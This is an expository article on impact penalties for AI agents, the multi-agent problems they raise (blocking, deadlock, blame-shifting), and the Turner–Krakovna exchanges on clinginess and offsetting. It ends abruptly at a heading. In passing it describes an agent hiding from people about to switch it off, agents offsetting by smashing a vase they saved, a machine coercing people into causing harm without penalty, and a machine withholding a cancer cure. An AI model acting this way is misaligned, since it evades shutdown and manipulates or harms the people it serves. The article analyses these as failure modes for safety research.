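# How impact-limited AI agents interact when each treats the others as part of its environment

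## Impact penalties, baselines and other agents

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. It measures change against a baseline, usually the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. Researchers developed the main versions between 2015 and 2020, nearly all of them for a single agent, and treated people and other machines as part of its environment. When several agents with such penalties share a world, each is part of the others' environment, and each agent's baseline depends on what the others do or would have done. The agents may then get in each other's way, cause harm that no penalty covers, or cancel each other's work.

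### Agents, rewards and the penalty

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot or a piece of software. The state describes the world at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent acts. The states, actions, rewards and transition rule make up a Markov decision process, the standard model for one agent. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this model in detail. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent's problem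 is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less than early ones.

A reward can leave out things the designer cares about. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room but forgets about a vase on a table along the way. If the shortest path runs through the table, the robot breaks the vase. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. The broken vase is her standard example, since the robot could have walked around the table.

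Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the remedy its general form, a goal minus a weighted penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, then split the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately:

$$\text{total reward} = r - \mu \cdot d(s; s')$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* the actual state, *s′* the baseline state, and *d* the deviation measure, which expresses the difference between the two states as a number. The weight μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. A penalty is more flexible than a prohibition. A robot cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for the eggs. But the few seconds that the other robot saves by walking through the table do not outweigh the penalty for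 the vase.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, with the vase whole and on its table. The robot is penalized when the world departs from that state, whether the robot breaks the vase, a cat knocks it over, or the owner gives it away. The robot therefore has an incentive to guard the vase against everyone.

Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and built a small simulated test for it. A conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person, and the robot has to reach a square elsewhere, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the plate off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, agents with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a starting-state baseline and either of the two main deviation measures (relative reachability and attainable utility, explained below) took the sushi away and scored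 0, even though the experimenters had picked the best of eight weights for each penalty.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on, and imagined sending the start signal through an unstable gas so that this world would have some small probability. Later authors instead simulated a run in which the agent takes only the null action, which stands for doing nothing. With this baseline, the cat breaks the vase in both worlds, so the robot is not penalized. In the sushi test, penalties with this baseline came close to the optimum.

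The inaction baseline has a different flaw. Suppose the table tilts, the vase slides towards the edge, and the designer rewards the robot for catching it. In the baseline world, where the robot does nothing, the vase breaks. The robot is therefore penalised for as long as the real vase stays whole, and it can end the penalty by collecting the reward and then dropping the vase. Krakovna and colleagues observed equivalent behaviour with a vase on a conveyor belt. Agents with an inaction baseline and a discounted relative-reachability penalty took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed.

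*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. This baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent is penalized once for catching the vase, at the moment the reward arrives, and from the next step on the baseline contains a whole vase. Every penalty with this baseline passed the conveyor-belt test. However, the baseline can miss delayed effects. A robot that sets a vase down on the sloping table has broken nothing yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates the actual and baseline worlds some way into the future, assuming it stays idle in each, and compares the results.

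*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a gap in even this repair with a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door. The robot then gains nothing by closing the door, since a broken vase is now the default. An inaction baseline counted from the beginning would give it a reason to close the door. So designers sometimes want an agent to undo its own changes. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) distinguishes reversing a means to the task (the open door) from reversing its result (the rescued vase), and concludes that no existing baseline permits the first and rules out the second.

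All the inaction baselines also depend on what counts as doing nothing. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and measured against a crash, coffee spilt over the seats doesn't count as a deviation. A baseline is a zero point for measuring impact and need not be a good outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) separates this use of a baseline from its use as a standard for judging performance.

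### Three ways to measure deviation

The simplest measure looks at whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, compares all states:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(s', x) - \text{reach}(s, x),\, 0\big)$$

The sum is over every state *x* in the set *S* of possible states. The value of reach(*s*, *x*) is between 0 and 1, and it falls as the number of steps the agent needs to get from *s* to *x* rises. Gains in reachability do not affect the penalty. In the undiscounted version, the number of steps does not matter. For example, a toy room has ten states, six with the vase whole and four with it broken, and the robot can move freely between states except from broken to whole. Breaking the vase puts six states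 out of reach, so the penalty is 6/10.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each of them, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward of that kind the agent can still expect, discounted, if it takes action *a* in state *s*. With ∅ for the null action, the penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

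and the agent maximises *r* − μ · Penalty / Scale, where the scale is normally the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅). The stepwise baseline sits inside the formula, in the comparison with ∅. In the authors' simulations five random auxiliary functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour, which suggests that damage tends to affect many goals at once.

The absolute value penalizes gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that hides from the people about to switch it off keeps more options than it would have by default, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize hiding. In these simulations, the agent never finishes its task if the penalty's weight, μ, is above 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which no auxiliary reward is attainable, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1 and the total is 1 − μ.

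The future-tasks method replaces the penalty with a bonus that the agent gets for remaining able to do other tasks later, provided it could also have done them had it stayed idle. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that future tasks and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. Both methods count harm to others only to the extent that it reduces what the agent itself could still do. A robot that locks a colleague in a storeroom incurs little penalty if none of its auxiliary goals involves the colleague or the room.

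Recent work mostly borrows from these measures rather than extending them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply an attainable-utility-style penalty to language-model agents. They replace the *Qᵢ* with scores from several overseers and raise the penalty's weight after each failure. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse. *HarvestBench* (2026), which uses no penalty, measures whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals not mentioned in their instructions.

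### Other agents as part of the environment

When several agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions. One of them, agent *i*, can nevertheless describe the world as if it were alone:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

*T* is the true transition rule, *s′* is the next state, *a₋ᵢ* stands for the other agents' actions, and π₋ᵢ for their policies. The sum averages over what the others are likely to do, so the resulting model no longer represents them separately. In that model, a neighbour who waters the flowers at noon is no different from a sprinkler on a timer. Agents trained this way are commonly called independent learners, the term used in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021). Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent methods suffice as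 long as the others keep their policies.

An impact penalty also needs a counterfactual, and the formula leaves open whether other agents' actions change in it. Suppose robot A carries its box into the aisle beside the table, and robot B, coming the other way, swerves to make room, hits the table and breaks the vase. A's penalty depends on what would have happened if A had done nothing from the start. If B's actions are held fixed, B still swerves and breaks the vase, so A is not penalized for it. If B can respond, it finds the aisle clear and drives straight on, the vase survives, and A is penalized for the breakage. B is penalized either way, because it would have hit nothing if it had stayed idle.

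The stepwise baseline complicates this further because it restarts the comparison from the actual state at every step. Turner and colleagues write that it "aims to allow for the response of other agents", by which they mean mainly humans. When the vase breaks, B's reaction to A's earlier move is already in the baseline, so A is penalized only if a rollout made when it entered the aisle predicted B's swerve.

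Holding the other agents' actions fixed isolates the marginal effect of one agent's action. Difference rewards, which reward each member of a team for its own contribution, use the same comparison. The marginal effect is straightforward to compute but handles joint side effects badly. These are harms that several agents' actions cause together but none causes alone. Suppose a table with a vase on it can hold one heavy box but collapses under two. If two robots each put a box on it, each is penalized for the full loss of the vase. If three robots do, none is penalized, because the other two boxes would have been enough to collapse the table.

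An action's effect can depend on how other agents respond. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient for sepsis. In one failed treatment, they estimated that the clinician would have had an 82 per cent chance of saving the patient by overriding the AI at step ten. About 46 per cent of that effect came through the decisions the two would have made afterwards, and the rest through the patient's condition. This is a single simulated case, but holding everyone's later actions fixed would have missed a large part of the effect. Including others' responses can also mislead. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) point out that a treatment the AI might have suggested can look better merely because it would have led the clinician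 to decide differently.

"Responding" can mean that B follows its old policy in a new situation, or that it chooses a new policy because it knows that A will be idle. *Discovering Agents* (2022) and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguish these cases as post-policy and pre-policy interventions. The impact measures described above do not include this distinction.

The difference matters most when the other agents learn. When B changes its policy, π₋ᵢ changes in the formula, and the transition rule changes with it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the underlying game stay the same. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that this change comes from the structured learning of the other agents, so an agent can't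 average it out as it could random noise.

For an agent with an impact penalty, the baseline also changes. If B learns to use a different aisle, A's null action leads to a different world, and a step that drew a penalty for a broken vase last week draws none today. Turner and colleagues proved that their learning procedure converges, but only for an ordinary Markov decision process, whose transition rule does not change. How serious this problem is in practice remains open. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier survey, reports that independent learners may fail to converge in theory but often perform acceptably. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Schimpf and Fluri warned that other agents alter the baselines and listed an extension to many agents as future work.

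### Blocking, blame-shifting and offsetting

Blocking is one of three problems that follow from this. It occurs when the penalty, or the need to avoid interference, leads an agent to prevent others from acting or leads agents to stop each other from finishing their tasks. The robot that takes away the sushi, a case of what some authors call clinginess, blocks a person who has no penalty. Two penalised robots could block each other in the same way.

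Blame-shifting happens when the way a baseline treats other agents causes harm to be attributed to another agent or to none. Robot A in the aisle avoids the penalty by accident. A more capable agent could cause the swerve deliberately, which is called scapegoating.

Finally, offsetting means cancelling a change to bring the world back towards the baseline, and another agent may have made that change. Under a starting-state baseline, everything B achieves counts as a deviation for A, so A has a reason to undo it. An inaction baseline protects B's work only if B would have done the same work without A, and a designer who treats B as part of the environment may never have checked whether it would.

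## Two robots that must share a corridor

A corridor too narrow for two robots is about the simplest place where impact penalties can lead to blocking. In a constructed example, robots A and B stand at opposite ends, and each either goes or waits. A robot earns 1 for going and 0 for waiting. If both go, they meet in the middle and do damage of size 1, say to a cabinet against the wall. Otherwise they do no damage.

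Each robot also receives an impact penalty of 4 times its marginal effect. When both go, each is penalized for the whole damage, like the two robots whose boxes collapsed the table, so each gets 1 − 4 = −3. A rule that divided the blame would change this entry. When only one robot goes, it has no harmful effect and gets 1. In each cell of the payoff table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes | B waits |
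|---|---|---|
| A goes | −3, −3 | 1, 0 |
| A waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither robot can gain by switching alone. "A goes, B waits" is an equilibrium because A would fall from 1 to 0 by waiting, and B would fall from 0 to −3 by going. "B goes, A waits" is another, for the same reasons. The other two pairs are not equilibria. If both go, either could gain 3 by waiting, and if both wait, either could gain 1 by going.

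There is also an equilibrium in which the robots choose at random. If B goes with probability *q*, A can expect from going

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-3) = 1 - 4q$$

and 0 from waiting. A is indifferent only at *q* = 1/4, and the same calculation applies to B, so each goes a quarter of the time. Both then wait with probability 3/4 × 3/4, or 9 times in 16. Exactly one goes 6 times in 16, and both go once in 16. Each robot earns 0 on average, the same as if it never moved, although the corridor could yield 1 every time. Yet this is the only equilibrium in which both robots follow the same rule, so it is a natural prediction for identical machines with no way to settle who yields.

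Raising the penalty makes the blocking worse. With a weight μ above 1, going is worth 1 − μ*q*, each robot goes with probability 1/μ, and both wait with probability (1 − 1/μ)². The probability that both wait is 56 per cent for a weight of 4, 81 per cent for 10 and 98 per cent for 100. Damage becomes rarer, falling to one encounter in 10,000 at a weight of 100, but only because the robots rarely enter the corridor.

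### What the robots learn from each other's absence

All this assumes that each robot's behaviour takes the other into account. Suppose instead that each robot learns alone in its own corridor. Damage only happens when two robots go, so the penalty there is always zero and the robot learns to go. When the designer puts the two together, both go, the cabinet breaks, and each scores −3. If learning has stopped by then, the same thing happens every time they meet.

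Training with a partner helps only if the partner behaves like the robot that comes down the corridor later. By the formula above, a robot learns to go if its training partner goes less than a quarter of the time, and learns to wait if its partner goes more often than that. Two robots that have both learned to go will collide, and two that have both learned to wait can wait for ever, because each learned the right response to its training partner rather than to the other robot.

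No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving every agent a general impact penalty. The closest work is *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), in which a central overseer penalizes agents for joint side effects, including in warehouse corridors. Each agent starts with a model that covers its own task but not the combined effects of the agents' actions, which matches the prediction for robots that learn alone.

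Robots that avoid collisions, however, have been studied extensively. A collision has the same payoff structure as the broken cabinet, since it takes two moving robots and waiting is usually safe. But the designer specifies this harm in advance, so these robots have no general impact penalty and no baseline for what the world would have been like without them. Experiments with them can show whether agents with such payoffs block each other or divide into roles, but can't show blame-shifting or offsetting. Nor can they be used to estimate how often blocking would occur under a penalty that also covered moved furniture or lost options.

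### One goes straight, the other gives way

The closest match to the payoff table comes from Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*. They trained two agents together on a 64-by-64 grid, where each had to cross from one edge to the opposite one. In one layout the agents faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at a right angle. Both learned with deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action. The agents received a reward for reaching the far edge, a large penalty for colliding or exiting on the wrong side, and a small penalty for each frame they took, which favoured short paths.

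Although the layouts are symmetric, one agent went straight to its target and the other worked around it, stepping aside in the head-on layout and waiting in the crossing one. The roles depended on chance. Whichever agent first happened to find the reward went on to perfect its straight path, and the other had to adapt.

Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this to Hawks and Doves, a model of animal conflict that John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973. In both, going straight scores highest, avoiding scores lower, and a collision scores lowest. The corridor's scores are 1, 0 and −3, and the agents reached the equivalent of one of the two unequal equilibria in Hawks and Doves. So agents don't have to choose at random and frequently block each other, at least if they learn together.

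Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report the number of training runs or the success rates, so their experiment shows that such a split can occur, but not how reliably. Each agent also learned its role with a particular partner. Two agents that had learned to go straight in separate runs would presumably collide, though the experiment did not test this. On an open grid, the agent that gives way still arrives a few steps later, so it loses less by yielding than it would in a corridor.

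### Sharing the swerve

Robots that calculate their movements instead of learning them ran into a related problem much earlier. A common method of avoiding a moving object uses its velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would lead the robot to collide with the object if the object kept its current velocity. The robot picks a velocity outside the set. In 2008, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha explained in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* why this goes wrong when the object is another robot using the same method.

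Suppose two robots approach head-on and need a relative sideways speed of 20 centimetres per second to miss each other. Each treats the other as a passive object and swerves by the full 20, in opposite directions, so their relative sideways speed is 40. At the next step, each calculates that the other's swerve is enough by itself. Its own swerve therefore has no marginal effect, so both robots straighten at the same moment. This puts them back on a collision course, and they can keep swerving and straightening in step.

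The remedy is for each robot to make half the correction. It chooses a new velocity that is the average of its current one and one outside the velocity obstacle. The velocities now ruled out for A form the reciprocal velocity obstacle:

$$RVO = \{\, v'_A \mid 2v'_A - v_A \in VO(v_B) \,\}$$

Here *v_A* and *v_B* are the current velocities, *v′_A* is A's new one, and *VO*(*v_B*) is the ordinary velocity obstacle. In the example, each robot swerves by 10. If A then went straight again, B's swerve alone would not be enough, so A keeps its new course. Van den Berg and colleagues proved that two robots will pass on the same side, without collision or oscillation, if each picks the permitted velocity nearest to its current one. The shares can also be unequal, for instance 30 and 70 per cent, as long as they add up to 100 per cent.

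The scheme depends on the other robot doing its part. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) notes that the scheme is unsuitable for avoiding an obstacle, since an obstacle does not react. A robot that makes only half the effort needed to miss a pillar will hit it. Robots using the scheme could also fall into "reciprocal dances", like two people who keep stepping to the same side, and researchers developed a hybrid version to prevent this. A corridor presents a more basic difficulty because the robots have no room to swerve, and if each goes halfway through, they block each other.

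### The freezing robot

Treating others as passive can also make a robot stop completely. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing-robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, even though a usable path normally exists.

Uncertainty can make a robot freeze, because its predictions about each pedestrian get less certain the further ahead it looks, until the places where somebody might be fill the whole room. But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that the robot can freeze even when it knows every person's path exactly. If people come towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. The people would make room, but a planner that predicts each person separately, as if the robot weren't there, can't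 represent this. In the corridor game, planning this way amounts to setting *q* to 1 and waiting.

Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the robot and the people together:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \psi(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n) \prod_i p(f_i \mid z_i)$$

Each *f* is a path, labelled *R* for the robot and numbered for the people, and *z* is the observations so far. The product on the right combines the separate predictions for each path, including the robot's own. The factor ψ lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Combinations in which everyone gives way a little now become likely, and the robot follows its own path in the most likely one.

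Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in 488 runs in which a robot had to cross six metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of the joint method did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted each person's movement separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced the crowd, but the team kept conditions as similar as possible for all the methods.

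People also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. Diners hardly noticed the first model in a crowd, so the team gave it a bulkier body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) treats a complete stop as the extreme case of a failure that also includes a car creeping across a junction. It points to a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, before any robot froze. The paper also includes the opposite error, such as a robot merging too quickly into a stream of pedestrians.

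### Deadlock

In the cafeteria, people could rescue a hesitant robot by stepping aside. When both parties are cautious machines, neither may do so. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, define a robot as deadlocked when its controller orders zero velocity although the robot has not reached its goal. They studied robots that head for their goals as directly as a safety rule allows. For two robots at distance *d*, with a required separation *D*, the rule limits the speed at which each may approach the other:

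$$\text{approach speed} \le \frac{\gamma\,(d^2 - D^2)}{4d}$$

The designer sets γ, which controls how late the robots may brake. With γ = 1 and a minimum separation of one metre, each robot may approach at up to 37.5 centimetres per second when they are two metres apart, about 5 centimetres per second when they are 1.1 metres apart, and not at all at one metre. The rule already divides the braking equally between them.

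Grover and colleagues proved that if two such robots meet head-on, each with its goal on the same line behind the other, they always deadlock. Making one robot more aggressive does not help, because that raises the speed it would choose without the rule but does not change the limit. The result fits the corridor game, where a strict rule corresponds to a penalty weight that grows without bound, and the chance that both robots wait approaches 1 as the weight grows. In a physical test, three small robots stalled this way until someone intervened by hand. Exact alignment is rare in practice, and a small nudge can free the robots, but there is no guarantee that they won't deadlock again.

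Learning does not remove the problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, simulated robots whose reward favoured progress towards a goal and penalised collisions and velocities that risked one. Groups of robots had to swap sides through a doorway 1.5 metres wide or a corridor of the same width and five metres long. A run succeeded only if every robot arrived within 1,000 steps without a collision. The table gives success rates in per cent for the learned behaviour alone and with a local planner that steps in when robots get stuck.

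| Robots | Doorway, alone | Doorway, with planner | Corridor, alone | Corridor, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.6 | 100 | 8.8 | 100 |
| 6 | 48.0 | 98.4 | 0 | 100 |
| 8 | 39.3 | 95.5 | 0 | 100 |

Wang and colleagues describe a "yield-stall" at the doorway, with robots on both sides giving way to each other indefinitely. They state that each figure comes from 100 runs, but 100 runs can't produce the fractions of a per cent they report, so the exact rates are doubtful. The difference in the corridor is far too large for that to matter.

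The planner decides which robot goes first, something that chance decided for Reddi and Vinnicombe's agents. A detector looks for signs of a jam, such as neighbouring robots that are all slow and making no progress. The planner then uses a small map of the area to work out an order in which the robots involved can pass, and gives each a list of points to follow. The robots keep their learned behaviour throughout and return to their own routes afterwards. Wang and colleagues proved that this clears the jam if a solution exists on the small map and each connected part of the map has at least two free cells.

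Robots can also decide which goes first without a planner. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a robot that detects a possible deadlock changes its speed just enough for one robot to clear the crossing point before the other arrives. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compared learned coordination with fixed rules in warehouses. Learning did better in congested layouts, particularly when the robots trained together and then acted separately. Where there was plenty of room, the rules remained competitive and needed less computation.

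### A third robot

Rules that work for every pair of robots can fail for three. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, simulated air taxis with a filter that corrects any manoeuvre about to bring two aircraft too close. Two aircraft passed each other safely. When a third joined, each pair could still have avoided each other if they had been alone, but the aircraft came closer than the safety distance because the turn that would have saved one pair worsened the conflict between another.

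Air taxis also cannot wait, because they must fly at 30 metres per second or more to stay up. Waiting is the option that makes the corridor game harmless when all else fails. An impact penalty for air taxis would need some other null action, as it would for the car on a winding road.

Choi and colleagues trained their aircraft to avoid such situations. The training penalizes an aircraft when more than one other is within a certain range and closing in, but not when only one is. In a simulation of eight air taxis merging into a single route, the average journey took 451 seconds when training included both this penalty and the filter, 618 when it included only the filter, and 676 when it included neither. Near-collisions were also rarest with the penalty. In a later test, three real drones finished a short course in 12.95 seconds, compared with 25.29 for drones trained without the filter. One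 of the slower drones missed a waypoint because the filter kept it away from the others during the test, and it had to come round again.

The choice of penalty mattered a great deal when Choi and colleagues compared nine ways of training simulated drones. One method halved the share of crowded encounters, from 5.4 per cent under the method they recommend to 2.7 per cent. But its drones reached an average of only 1.26 of their two waypoints, against 1.78 under the recommended method. The robots in the corridor face the same trade-off between being cautious around each other and completing their tasks.

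Finding a method that is safe, fast and free of deadlock is still an open problem, according to Rajagopal and Chandra's *FASTFUNNELS* (2026). Their approach has a group of robots follow a shared moving ellipse that stretches and narrows to fit the space ahead. In simulations with up to six racing cars, it completed 89 per cent of runs at an average of 7.7 metres per second, while the rival methods either failed or managed less than 2. One trade-off is that the distance between cars becomes a soft constraint, which a car may violate for a penalty, so the method does not guarantee that they never collide.

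## A robot, a person and a vase: who answers for the other's action

In the corridor game, both robots choose at the same time, and each is penalized for all the damage. Often, though, one agent acts first and another responds. Suppose a robot slides a vase across a table, bringing it within reach of a person, who knocks it over. The designer must decide whether to penalize the robot for the breakage. Alex Turner, who later developed attainable utility preservation, found in 2018 that either choice gives the robot a bad incentive.

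A robot that is penalized for whatever people do in response to its actions has an incentive to stop them from doing it. Turner called this clinginess. A robot that is never penalized for people's responses can cause damage without penalty by getting a person to do it, which is called scapegoating. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, written later that year, Turner recalled taking the dilemma as strong evidence that impact has no simple definition.

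One of Turner's examples was a small forest fire in California. Someone might light it, persuade somebody else to light it, accidentally provoke somebody into lighting it, set off a chain of events that ends with somebody lighting it, or cause it through a butterfly effect. Most people assign less responsibility as the cause becomes less direct. Turner suspected that this reflects how little people can foresee. An agent with perfect foresight would know in every case that the forest will burn if it acts and won't otherwise.

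### One choice, repeated choices and the general case

Turner looked for a rule that would penalize a machine, M, only for its own side effects and not for those of H, which stands for a person or for everyone else combined. Turner assumed that the machine could identify every agent around it, predict them perfectly and list side effects as separate items, such as a particular vase breaking. He doubted that a real machine could reliably identify all the agents.

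In the simplest setting each side makes one choice. The machine might face two buttons, one that razes a city for 0.001 units of reward and one that does nothing. Write *E*(*H*, *M*) for the set of side effects, immediate and delayed, that follow if the person and the machine carry out their plans, and ∅ for doing nothing. The machine pays for

$$E(H, M) \setminus E(H, \varnothing)$$

where the backslash removes from the first set everything that also appears in the second. This is the inaction baseline. The city survives if the machine does nothing, so the machine pays for the city. The person has no chance to react, so nothing the person does can end up on the machine's account.

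Next, let both sides act many times, with the same buttons available at every turn and the same effects from each. The person can now watch the machine and change course. Say the machine opens a window, and the person, seeing this, turns off the heating. Had the machine stayed idle, the heating would have stayed on, so the first formula charges the machine for the cold radiators as well as the window. Turner's correction was to give the person the same actions in both worlds:

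$$E(H, M) \setminus E(H|M, \varnothing)$$

Here *H*|*M* means what the person does after seeing the machine carry out its plan. The heating goes off in both worlds and cancels out, so the machine is penalized only for the window, which is its marginal effect.

The correction works only when neither the robot's nor the person's actions change what the other can do, which is not true in general. For example, the robot pushes the vase to the left, and the person then breaks it, which was impossible before the push. In the comparison world, the vase has not been moved, so the same swing misses it. The robot is therefore penalized for the person's decision to break the vase.

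Turner's answer was to compare one step at a time. At each step *t* the machine runs two simulations. In one it follows its plan up to and including step *t* and then stops, and in the other it stops one step earlier. To excuse the person's response, the simulations must also leave out whatever the person does from that step on. Written to make this explicit, the difference is

$$D_t = E(H^{:t-1}, M^{:t}) \setminus E(H^{:t-1}, M^{:t-1})$$

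where the superscript gives the last step at which each side acts. At step 1 the machine pushes the vase in one simulation and not in the other, and the vase stays whole in both. At step 2, when the person swings, the machine does nothing in either simulation, so there is no difference to charge for. The machine pays for moving the vase and not for the breakage. If the person's policy kept running after step *t*, the breakage would appear in the first simulation and not in the second, and the machine would pay for it after all.

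One flaw remained. A robot that knocks a vase off a table and catches it has broken nothing, yet the simulation that stops after the knock ends with a broken vase. Turner therefore counted only those effects that also occur when the machine completes its plan:

$$\bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \big( D_t \cap E(H, M) \big)$$

*T* is the number of steps in the plan, and each effect counts once. The number of simulations grows with *T* but not with the number of people *H* represents.

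This removes the reason for clinginess but allows scapegoating. The machine could threaten the person, or coerce them more directly, and incur no penalty for what the person then did. Turner considered an extra penalty for eliminating the person but pointed out that other forms of coercion would remain. It is hard to find a value-neutral rule that distinguishes a machine that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something harmless, after which someone decides to break a vase. Turner guessed that any neat solution might use something like the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

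### Krakovna's objections

Victoria Krakovna liked the step-by-step comparison, partly because it discourages offsetting. She suggested extending the excuse from people to anything in the environment that can react to the robot. She also raised a more serious problem, delayed effects. A robot that puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt, like the one that sets a vase on a sloping table, is penalized only if the penalty already covers putting it there. In a vase factory, however, the belt may carry vases to the next stage of production, and the robot should be free to use it. The penalty would therefore have to reflect detailed knowledge of causes and effects in each workplace. Where that knowledge was incomplete, the robot could cause damage through effects too intricate to predict.

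Turner agreed that the objection was correct for the proposal as stated, and clarified that both simulations run on long after step *t*, as in an inaction rollout, so the robot is penalized when it puts the vase down. Turner conceded that predicting butterfly effects is demanding, but said the first aim was to find a solution for a machine with unlimited computing power. The clarification handles a belt that is already moving, but not one that somebody else switches on in response, because the excuse removes that person's action from both simulations.

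Krakovna also questioned whether penalizing a machine for people's reactions must make it clingy. Preventing people from acting is itself a large effect, so the penalty might instead lead the machine to avoid undue influence over them. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the machine a strong incentive for offsetting.

Turner suggested a variant that would penalize any difference between the changes that happen and those that would have happened by default. Krakovna objected with the case of a machine deflecting an asteroid that would have killed everyone. The baseline then contains no human activity, so everything people do afterwards counts as a deviation, and the machine has a reason to stop it.

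Krakovna suggested there might be a second trade-off, between offsetting and manipulation. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but lets the machine cause effects through other people without penalty. The inaction baseline penalizes those effects but can reward offsetting. She wondered whether some combination could avoid both problems, but neither she nor Turner produced one.

In a later exchange, Krakovna and Turner considered the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts. Krakovna argued that once the machine has acted, people's reactions are part of the baseline, so the machine has no reason to interfere with them. But the penalty calculated before the action includes those reactions, because the rollout predicts them, so the machine will prefer actions to which people react less. She thought this was desirable because it also discourages scapegoating. Turner worried about a machine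 that restricts people's reactions in advance as tightly as it can. Even a mild version of this could do harm. For example, a machine that discovers a cure for cancer might keep it secret because publishing it would lead people to cure patients.

By then, Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* had traced the mistake to thinking about "effects on the world" and proposed attainable utility preservation instead. This measure improves on the earlier formulas because it doesn't require a list of agents or a record of who broke what. But its simulations still have to include people's behaviour, and the designer still has to decide whether the simulated people respond to the agent.

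In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), gave a more dangerous example than the open front door. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that has accelerated towards a red light has no reason to brake for a pedestrian, because the baseline already includes the collision.

### Sushi and a pallet

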